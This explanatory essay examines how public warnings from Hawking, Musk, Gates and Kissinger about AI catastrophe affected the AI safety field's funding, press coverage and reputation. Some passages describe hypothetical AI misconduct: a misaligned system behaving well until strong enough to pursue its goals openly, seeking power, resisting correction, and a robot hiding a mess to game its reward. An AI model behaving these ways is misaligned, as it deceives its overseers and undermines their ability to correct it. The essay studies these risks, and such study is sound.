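# Public figures who warn of AI catastrophe, and what their support does to the field's reputation

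## Why it matters who warns about AI

Since 2014, people who became known for work outside AI research have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The physicist Stephen Hawking was among the earliest. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote an essay on the dangers of AI in 2018, and heads of government, clergy and Prince Harry have since given speeches or signed warnings. The gravest danger under discussion is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI safety field ("the field") consists of the researchers and organisations that work to prevent such a catastrophe. It is related to AI research as a whole but is much smaller.

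An endorsement is a public statement by a well-known person that the risk of AI catastrophe is serious, whether in an essay, a speech or a signed letter. People disagree about whether endorsements help the field. Endorsements can bring press coverage and meetings with ministers, but they can also associate a technical research programme with someone who cannot explain it.

### The argument behind the warnings

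The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The intention is hard to state because people value many things at once, and a goal that leaves out one of them can lead to terrible results if a powerful system pursues it hard enough. Greater intelligence does not obviously help. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) explains the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A machine that maximises paperclip production could be brilliant at it and have no reason to care that its makers wanted something else. It is also hard to check whether a system has the right goals, because one with the wrong goals would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to pursue them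 openly. Häggström judged in 2024 that nobody had yet presented a convincing plan for solving the problem.

The argument for existential risk starts with the claim that engineers can probably build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, since evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search. If they build it without solving the alignment problem, its goals may conflict with theirs. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so such a system would tend to compete with humans for control, and humans could lose control permanently. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises: by 2070, (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an acceptable cost; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned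 ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over humans; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has no power left; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough subjective probability and estimated about a 5% chance that all six are true.

A sceptic needs to reject only one premise of the argument for AI catastrophe, and the evidence for the premises is uneven. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concentrates on misalignment and power-seeking and gives some other claims only a shallow review in an appendix. Researchers also disagree about capability. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of 475 researchers in a March 2025 survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence,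 though that view is compatible with expecting another approach to succeed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the prominent disputes over AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes societies more than disagreements about the technology itself. If so, newspaper readers can't wait for experts to settle the matter by measurement and have to judge partly by who is speaking.

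### The field around 2014

In 2014 the AI safety field was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts almost all of its work at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which spent $1.75 million between them. The tally covers only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, so it leaves out computer scientists who studied software verification and control for other reasons. The Oxford institute worked mainly on broad questions of strategy, while MIRI pursued a narrow technical agenda with little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that it raised $1,237,557 in contributions and grew from one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 to four by March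 2015. Two newer bodies, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, did much of the outreach.

The field had a poor reputation among AI researchers. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of their subject. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. They associated such ideas with futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public. The group that examined these ideas suggested outreach to tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Some panelists wanted more research to define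 an intelligence explosion, but a young computer scientist reading the report would have had little doubt that senior colleagues were skeptical.

The field's early associations may have further hurt its reputation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the early work as closely tied to transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human biological limits through technology, and lists the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders. GiveWell (2010), a charity evaluator, considered the risks from AI enormous and thought it "a shame that many laugh off such discussion", but did not think MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a strong choice for donors.

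Endorsements were already a test of credibility in those years. In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the Singularity Institute offered Thiel and Tallinn as its two most impressive supporters. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, remained unconvinced. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he listed "Lack of impressive endorsements" directly after "Weak arguments" among his reasons to doubt the institute's competence. He reasoned that claims with such enormous implications, if argued well, ought to win better-known backers. He also wanted backers to have endorsed the institute's actual argument. He knew of no statement on record in which Thiel or the futurist Ray Kurzweil agreed with its specific views, and after watching them speak he suspected that they disagreed.

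There was some support inside AI research. Tallinn, a donor, told GiveWell (2011) that a Google developer, Moshe Looks, had said at a conference that AI developers should listen to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker. But this was a single secondhand remark, and it conflicts with the view of a panel that the profession's own society had assembled.

### How a messenger changes a message

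Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles under different names. One was about whether engineers could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. A net 36% of readers moved towards its conclusion when it carried the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime work on the atomic bomb, compared with zero when it carried the name of the Soviet newspaper Pravda. These groups had only 25 and 36 readers, and on one of the four topics the less credible source did slightly better. Across all four topics, the average net movement was 23.0% for the more credible sources and 6.6% for the less credible ones. The gap faded within weeks, as readers came to separate what they had read from who had written it. Oppenheimer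 was also an expert on atomic energy, and audiences that care about expertise will notice if a celebrity who warns about AI lacks it, even though the celebrity may be just as trusted.

An elite cue is a leader's position that followers adopt, and opponents may reject, without weighing the argument. For example, a voter with no opinion on a trade treaty backs it because her party's leader does, while her neighbour, who votes for the other side, turns against it for the same reason. An elite cue can therefore gain support among some voters and lose it among others. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, concluded that it is important for the speaker and audience to share an identity, although their experiment with competing messages gave mixed results.

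Framing is the selection of what a problem is about, who causes it and what should be done. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, adds moral judgment and notes that a frame also works by what it omits. In an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, people watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those who saw the rally presented as a matter of free speech expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who saw it presented as a disturbance of public order. Druckman observes in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* that opinion often depends on which frames elites choose. They can frame the danger of AI in many ways, for example as an unsolved engineering problem, which calls for research, or as a contest between great powers, which calls for winning it.

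Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, rather than on what they think about them. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The importance these voters gave to the main issues matched the emphasis on those issues in major news items almost exactly, with a correlation of .967. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the AI harms that English-language news outlets in 27 countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024 into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones.

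The social amplification of risk is the process by which media, experts and institutions raise or lower public concern about a hazard. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation, but it frightened people across the United States and led to stricter regulation of the whole industry. The process can also lower concern, as the AI researchers' panel intended when it proposed reassuring outreach in 2009.

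### Four effects, three audiences

An endorsement can affect the field in four ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can draw attention to the risk, which shows up in news coverage and polls. It can give researchers, or people who share their concerns, access to decision-makers through meetings, invitations to testify or official posts. It can change the researchers' credibility, so that an audience takes them more or less seriously. It can also change the framing, or what the audience believes the problem to be. In 2017 AI Impacts said that public outreach was scarce because the field's own organisations feared framing the issues badly.

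The four can conflict. For example, a much-loved retired astronaut might write in a Sunday newspaper that armed robots will turn on humanity within ten years. Papers abroad reprint the article, and the defence minister invites her to his office, where she brings two researchers who work on the alignment problem. The field has gained attention and access. But it loses credibility with AI researchers at the universities, who find two technical mistakes in the article and from then on think of the astronaut whenever either of the two alignment researchers submits a paper. The government also starts work on a different problem, because the minister thinks the danger is robots with guns. He orders a review of military procurement, while the two alignment researchers had hoped for money to study the goals of ordinary software.

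In the story, the public, policymakers and AI researchers all reacted to the same article and formed different opinions. The field's reputation consists of all three opinions. The public can put pressure on governments but mostly learns about the subject from the press. Policymakers control budgets and laws, and they may care as much about who else is worried as about the argument. AI researchers can judge the technical claims, and the field depends on them for recruits and to be taken seriously in the profession. Praise from one audience is poor evidence of what another thinks. Horvitz and Selman noted in 2009 that concern about radical outcomes was growing in the general population while their panel of experts felt comfortable.

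### Why timing proves little

It is hard to tell how much an endorsement contributes to a rise in coverage or funding when several possible causes coincide, as they did in 2014. MIRI wrote that public outreach about its concerns "massively increased" that year even though its own efforts had declined. It credited several causes together: *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom; the public warnings of Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk; and the two new organisations. Spending in the field then roughly doubled in 2015, to $3.3 million, and doubled again in 2016. AI Impacts dates the growth from the publication of Bostrom's book, but someone else could use the same figures to date it from Hawking's warning. Most of the 2015 increase came from MIRI's expansion and from the first researchers in industry, both of which can be explained without a celebrity's endorsement.

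Media coverage may also prompt endorsements, since famous people tend to comment on what is already in the news. Or a separate event, such as a new AI product, may prompt both. Two open letters about AI risk appeared in spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Häggström warns that "plenty of confounders", meaning other possible causes of the same change, make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the effects of the resulting burst of publicity.

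McCombs and Shaw faced the same difficulty and acknowledged that their near-perfect correlation did not prove an effect. The reverse explanation was unlikely, though, because five of the nine news outlets they studied were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill. Hovland and Weiss could test for an effect more directly because they chose which name appeared under each article. No one can run that kind of experiment on Hawking's 2014 warning. For real endorsements, the best available evidence is usually a document in which an official, donor or researcher gives the endorsement as a reason for acting, or a comparison with a similar moment when nobody famous spoke.

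## Hawking, Musk and Gates, 2014–2015

### The warnings, May 2014 to January 2015

On 1 May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published the warning that people remember as Hawking's, an article he wrote with three colleagues: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, also at MIT. A version of the text was already online in April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

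The four tied their article to the release of the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They wrote that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. It might then outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people can't understand. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that almost nobody did serious research on this outside four non-profit institutes, namely the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the two newer bodies in Cambridge and Massachusetts.

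Hawking and his colleagues made part of the argument for existential risk, but they left out the alignment problem and did not explain why a machine's goals would differ from its makers'. They gave no probability or date, and they asked for research but not for legislation.

Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, and newspaper readers could easily miss him. The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline, above a line crediting "a group of leading scientists", and left the other three names to the notes at the end. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* did mention the others in its headline. Within days the Huffington Post ran an article headed "Stephen Hawking is terrified of artificial intelligence", and by October The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* was calling the piece "his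 essay". Editors chose the name that would attract readers. Russell's would have carried more weight with computer scientists, who could now treat the warning as a physicist's opinion about their subject.

The four scientists were also less independent of the field than they looked. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre that they praised, as Moss (2014) mentioned when the university's philosophy faculty publicised the article. Tegmark was also a founder of the Massachusetts one, the Future of Life Institute. The notes in the Independent gave their university posts and books but neither of these connections. The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that the four had cited its work. So this was only partly a case of an outsider discovering the problem, because the field had also recruited a famous friend.

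In June 2014 Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told CNBC that AI could have some scary outcomes and that he did not know what to do about them. The remarks drew little attention, according to Emerj, a market-research company that compiled a timeline of his statements. On 3 August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." On 24 October an audience member at an MIT aerospace symposium asked him about AI. He replied that, if he had to guess, it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Scripps News quoted him as adding, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon.

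Silicon Republic reported that Musk also said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. This was the only policy proposal in any of these early statements, but his comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" overshadowed both the proposal and his hedging. In *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, Kedmey (2014) wrote for Time that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had offered a guess in answer to a question he had not chosen.

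Hawking made a blunter claim of his own in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014. Rory Cellan-Jones was asking him about new software that used a simple form of AI to help him speak by predicting his next word. Hawking said that primitive forms of AI had been very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He argued that such a system would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. Cellan-Jones (2014), in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a decently long time.

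Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined them on 28 January 2015 while answering questions from the public on Reddit. He wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Musk's warnings may therefore have encouraged Gates to give his own, though Gates could have held the same view for years without anyone asking him about it.

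### The open letter and Musk's money

In the first days of January 2015, between Hawking's interview and Gates's comment, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies together with people from the field at a conference in Puerto Rico. It kept journalists out, but an open letter followed within about a week. The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction.

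Hawking and Musk signed the letter, as did Russell, Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind, and deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, also signed, and the letter cited their panel as a forerunner. The letter greatly changed who was publicly associated with the field, but the change in what AI researchers believed was smaller, because someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could comfortably sign such a mild text. LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of the argument for existential risk.

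The public understood the letter differently. When Hawking took questions on Reddit later in 2015, one person asked about the letter that "you, Elon Musk, and many other prominent science figures" had signed to warn society about AI. The exchange, which the Future of Life Institute published, suggests that at least this reader had mistaken a research proposal for a warning and remembered none of the AI researchers who supported it.

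A longer document on research priorities, by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, accompanied the letter. It divided the technical work into four parts. *Verification* means proving that software meets its specification, for example that a self-driving car always brakes for an obstacle its sensors detect. *Validity* means checking that the specification was the right one, since a car that meets it perfectly may still behave badly in a situation its designers never considered. *Security* means preventing attackers from tampering with the car. *Control* means that people can correct the car if something goes wrong on the road. Each part applies to both ordinary software and superintelligence, though control is much harder with superintelligence because the system might have reasons to resist correction. A computer scientist could work on any of the four without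 agreeing that humanity was in danger.

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research of this kind, more than five times what the field's two main organisations had spent in all of 2014. A panel of experts reviewed the nearly 300 proposals the institute received. In July 2015 the institute announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 teams, most of them at universities. Russell and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, each received one, and Emerj singled out Wallach's project. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new centre for strategic research that Bostrom would lead.

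The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making group that had grown out of GiveWell, added about $1.2 million to Musk's money. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, had in 2012 listed a lack of impressive endorsements among his objections to MIRI. By 2015 he could have pointed to Hawking, Gates and Musk, but the group said it made the grant because there were more good proposals than Musk's money could pay for. Those proposals existed because Musk had offered to fund them, so his gift did more than his warning to draw in a second donor. This is one of the few connections between events in these years for which someone recorded a reason at the time.

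### How far the warnings travelled

Emerj credited Musk's celebrity with making fears about AI "media-worthy", when they had previously been confined to niche websites. The Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Will the machines take over?* that when Musk worries, "the world listens". Two Brazilian researchers tried to measure whether people had listened.

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, examined Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find when significant numbers of people began to connect AI with risk. The risk they connected with it was mostly existential, and the association became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, which included Musk's "demon" remark and Hawking's BBC interview. Neri and Cozman interpreted this as a case of the social amplification of risk, and concluded that public statements had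 changed people's perception of the risk, "instead of actual disasters". That would make AI unusual, because no accident like Three Mile Island had set off the fear.

The date is the best-supported part of this finding. It fits the celebrity explanation, but it fits the influence of Bostrom's book about as well, since the book was published that summer and Musk was recommending it. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that fully explaining how the perception spread would require a network analysis tracing who passed the idea to whom. Twitter's users were also younger and more interested in technology than most people, and Musk was one of the site's celebrities, so a study of Twitter was likely to find him important. Their evidence shows that these users came to associate AI with extinction late in 2014 and makes public statements the most likely trigger, but it isn't enough to determine how much Musk,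 Hawking and Bostrom each contributed.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analysed thirty years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, five years before Hawking's article. The discussion was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI had grown in the most recent years studied. Hawking, Musk and Gates may therefore have changed the tone of coverage more than its volume.

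Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, found an even later rise. She searched a large database of English-language news for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 published since 2005. The numbers began to climb only around 2017, which she attributed to advances in machine learning and growing ethical concerns. Her search term may explain the apparent contradiction with Neri and Cozman. Musk had said "existential threat" and Hawking "the end of the human race", so a search for "existential risk" would miss many of the reports about them. Journalists may also have needed a few years to adopt the field's own term. Nerlich noticed that from 2015 onwards Musk's name appeared more often in the British articles, alongside Bostrom and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Together, the three studies support a burst of public attention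 at the end of 2014, but they give little reason to think that two or three celebrities started the long rise in coverage.

### Experts outside their own subject

Neri and Cozman called the people who moved public opinion "experts". Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, thinks the word conceals the problem. In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Galanos argues that the intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs who warned about AI between 2014 and 2018 were undeniably experts in other subjects but had questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos calls them "expanding experts".

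Sociologists who study expertise have mostly compared specialists with the lay public, asking for instance whether patients can know things about a disease that their doctors don't. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, instead describes how a scientist gains prestige in one domain and uses it to become a spokesman in another. Hawking earned his authority with work on black holes. When journalists asked him about AI, the audience trusted him there too, without checking whether he knew the subject.

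Galanos assembled a chronology of press statements and traced their influence on government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The statements appeared in these documents, while people who build AI systems were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommended that governments include them. Citations in government documents are better evidence than a rise in tweets that the warnings reached officials, though citing a warning takes less conviction than acting on it.

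The warnings put superintelligence on the agenda of the White House and the European Parliament, but documents from both suggest that neither made it a priority. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the White House in October 2016, considered the danger of superintelligence and judged that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". In a resolution on robotics in February 2017, the European Parliament acknowledged that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but most of its requests concerned matters such as who should pay when a robot injures someone.

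Galanos's criticism fits Musk, whose comparison of AI to a demon was his own, better than it fits the article in the Independent. Russell knew as much about AI as anyone a government could have invited, and he helped write that article, which made Hawking an expanding expert. Galanos acknowledges that Russell supported Hawking's statements and presents this as an irony, but it is also an objection to the theory. If a specialist gives a famous colleague the argument, the colleague's fame spreads the specialist's view. The colleague then needs only to repeat it accurately, which Hawking did fairly well.

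Other specialists objected when public figures spoke for them. When Musk called for regulation in 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT answered that nobody could sensibly regulate a danger whose form they could not foresee. Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019, who worried that hype could damage their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many admitted to exaggerating slightly themselves to win funding. Researchers thus had an interest in a public that was impressed by AI but not frightened of it, which may have influenced their dismissals of the warnings.

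### Ridicule, and the answers to it

The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His point was that nobody knew how to get from the AI of 2015 to a superintelligence, just as nobody had yet landed on Mars. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell instead compared AI development to a plan, already under way, to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. AI companies were spending billions to build superintelligence, so it was reasonable to ask about the dangers in advance.

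The two men disagreed more about how early work had to start than about how far off advanced AI was. If a problem will take thirty years to solve and will arrive in forty, work has to start within the decade. Ng's position is strongest if early work would be wasted because nobody can yet describe the system that needs controlling. The research priorities of January 2015 partly answered that objection, since verification and security were useful for existing software. But they could not show that the results would carry over to a machine far more intelligent than its makers.

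The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gives a mock prize called the Luddite Award to people it considers enemies of technical progress. In January 2016 it gave the 2015 award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking, arguing that their talk would frighten the public and hold back a technology that could do enormous good. Russell thought it odd to define "Luddite" in a way that included Musk and Gates, as well as Alan Turing, who had raised similar worries in the 1950s. None of them had asked anyone to stop developing AI, and people can work on making a technology safe without opposing it, as nuclear engineers who work on containment do.

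Atkinson's fear did not come true in those years either, as investment in AI grew despite two years of apocalyptic headlines. Galanos cites a report in which McKinsey estimated that large technology companies spent between $20 billion and $30 billion on AI in 2016, and that outside investment had more than tripled since 2013.

A more damaging charge was that the people who understood AI did not share the concern. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered it in *AI Researchers on AI Risk* in May 2015. Journalists had been contrasting worried celebrities with calm specialists, so he listed specialists who were worried, beginning with Russell. The list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; and Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work lay behind much of modern speech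 recognition. Alexander also argued that sceptics and believers differed mainly in emphasis. Both accepted that a few bright people might begin work on the problem and that nobody should panic, but the sceptics stressed avoiding panic and the believers stressed starting the work.

Alexander's list disproved the claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned. He compiled it by looking for researchers who were, so it could not show how many there were overall.

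The one survey available was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In 2012 and 2013, they surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited authors in the subject. Of the 549 people asked, 170 answered. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and thought superintelligence likely within thirty years after that. On average, respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe, at 18%.

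Two-thirds of the answers came from the two conference groups, who had chosen to attend meetings on this kind of question. In a talk on *AI hype and experts* (2019), Galanos called the data behind Bostrom's book suspicious on the matter of expertise. The most-cited authors are the best check on that suspicion, though only 29 of them replied. They gave a similar date for high-level machine intelligence, with an even chance by 2050, but put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 8%. The composition of the sample therefore inflated the average estimate of danger, though the most-cited authors who replied still considered an existential catastrophe a real possibility.

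Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, also distrusted the survey and did his own. In March 2016 he wrote to the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had convened the 2009 panel, and asked when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% said between ten and twenty-five years, 67.5% said more than twenty-five, and 25% said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups into a single figure of 92.5% and published the result in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

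Etzioni's respondents were more eminent than most of Müller and Bostrom's, and his response rate was higher. But he had not asked them about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had at least asked about outcomes. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out this omission in the same magazine in November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. A fellow who ticked "more than 25 years" could have expected superintelligence in 2045 and been very worried about it. The answer is also compatible with Bostrom's own view, since he had never claimed that superintelligence was close. Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because Etzioni's figures are good evidence that leading researchers did not expect superintelligence soon, but hardly any evidence about whether they feared it.

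The most authoritative rebuke came in September 2016 from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, which Horvitz had set up to report every few years. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the report of its first panel of 17 members, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said that machines with long-term goals of their own did not exist and were unlikely to in the near future. This was a reasonable finding for a study of AI's effects on a typical North American city over the fifteen years to 2030. Hawking and Gates had been talking about decades, so they and the panel disagreed less than the press might have supposed. But the panel went further in one remark, describing a race of superhuman robots as probably not even possible. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing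 that they had always known there would never be a cure.

### Whether the money was worth the ridicule

The field gained more than it lost in 2014–2015. A subject that had occupied two small organisations acquired 37 funded teams, a list of technical problems and the signatures of leading AI researchers. The ridicule was public and sometimes came from eminent scientists, but it is hard to find anyone who lost a grant or a post because of it, although such losses would leave few records. The field's reputation was not high even before Hawking and Musk began to talk about AI risk. Nerlich recalls that when the Cambridge centre opened in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

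Fame deserves less of the credit than this suggests. Musk's $10 million paid for the grants, and the same sum from an unknown billionaire would have bought the same research. Russell and Tegmark did the organising that turned concern into a research programme. Hawking and Gates gave it no money, and the only measured effect of their statements is the attention they drew. Their public concern may have made it easier for young researchers to admit an interest in the subject, which would be a real gain in credibility, but no survey from those years tested this.

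Researchers who took up the new agenda also kept some distance from the warnings. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described small cases of the alignment problem, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because nobody had told it to avoid it, or from covering up a mess because its reward depended on seeing none. They noted that people had discussed AI accidents in terms of extreme scenarios, which they thought were unnecessary for useful work and could lead to imprecise speculation. Leaving those scenarios out helped make the subject respectable in machine learning.

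The endorsements did the most harm through their framing of the danger. Musk's image of a demon suggested that AI would be malevolent, and Ng mocked this idea when he spoke of AI "turning evil". In July 2015 Hawking and Musk signed a second letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons, a danger that comes from machines doing exactly what their owners want. Nerlich, a careful reader of the press, writes that 2015 began with this letter and does not mention the January letter on research. A year after Musk's demon remark, Hawking tried to correct the impression in his answers on Reddit. He wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", because a superintelligent system would be very good at achieving its goals and those goals might not match ours. This was the best short statement of the alignment problem that any of the celebrities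 produced.

Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, but the largest sum that followed the warnings went mainly to developing it, not to safety research. In December 2015 a group that included Musk and Peter Thiel announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The Financial Times, which Nerlich quotes, reported that they "and others" had put together $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Galanos credits Musk alone with more than $1 billion, but the newspaper's wording does not support that.

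## Kissinger's 2018 essay and how researchers received it

In May 2018 the American magazine The Atlantic published *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay about AI by Henry Kissinger, who was 94 and had been national security adviser and secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford. It is a signed, first-person essay written for the magazine's June issue, though people sometimes call it an interview. Kissinger was not a scientist like Hawking and had not run a technology company as Musk and Gates had, and he told his readers that he lacked technical competence.

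### How Kissinger came to write about AI

Kissinger became interested in AI at a conference on relations between Europe and North America. He was about to skip a session on the subject, but the opening persuaded him to stay. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge champions at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to control territory. Nobody had programmed its strategy. Given the rules, it played innumerable games against itself and learned from its mistakes until it was better than the people who had taught it. In the months that followed, a program called AlphaGo beat the world's best players. Kissinger wondered whether humanity might meet the same fate as the Incas, who had faced a Spanish culture they could not understand.

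Kissinger told a livelier version in late 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. He said he had been trying to avoid the talk when Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in, although the two hardly knew each other. Slashdot's *Former Google CEO and Henry Kissinger* repeats a report in Time that this happened in 2016 at the Bilderberg conference, a private annual gathering of politicians and executives. The date in Kissinger's essay, three years before its publication, is more plausible, because AlphaGo had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol by the time the conference met in June 2016.

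After the talk, Kissinger organised informal discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, which made him more worried. In a 2019 speech quoted in The Sociable's *'I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit'* (2025), he recalled that Schmidt had introduced him to many AI researchers. Google owned DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, so Kissinger learned about AI partly through the firm whose product had alarmed him. But when Schmidt invited him to speak at Google, he began by telling the audience that he considered the company a threat to civilization.

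### Three concerns and a commission

Kissinger listed three concerns about AI, which overlap with the alignment problem to different degrees. One way to judge the overlap is to ask whether each concern would remain if engineers could reliably make AI systems do what the engineers intend.

Kissinger worried first that AI may achieve unintended results because it lacks the context to interpret human instructions. His example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl. Tay soon began producing racist and sexist messages. Kissinger attributed this to its inability to define "friendly" and "reasonable", and added that people themselves disagree about what is offensive. He then asked whether engineers can detect and correct such a program early, or whether slight deviations might cascade over time into "catastrophic departures".

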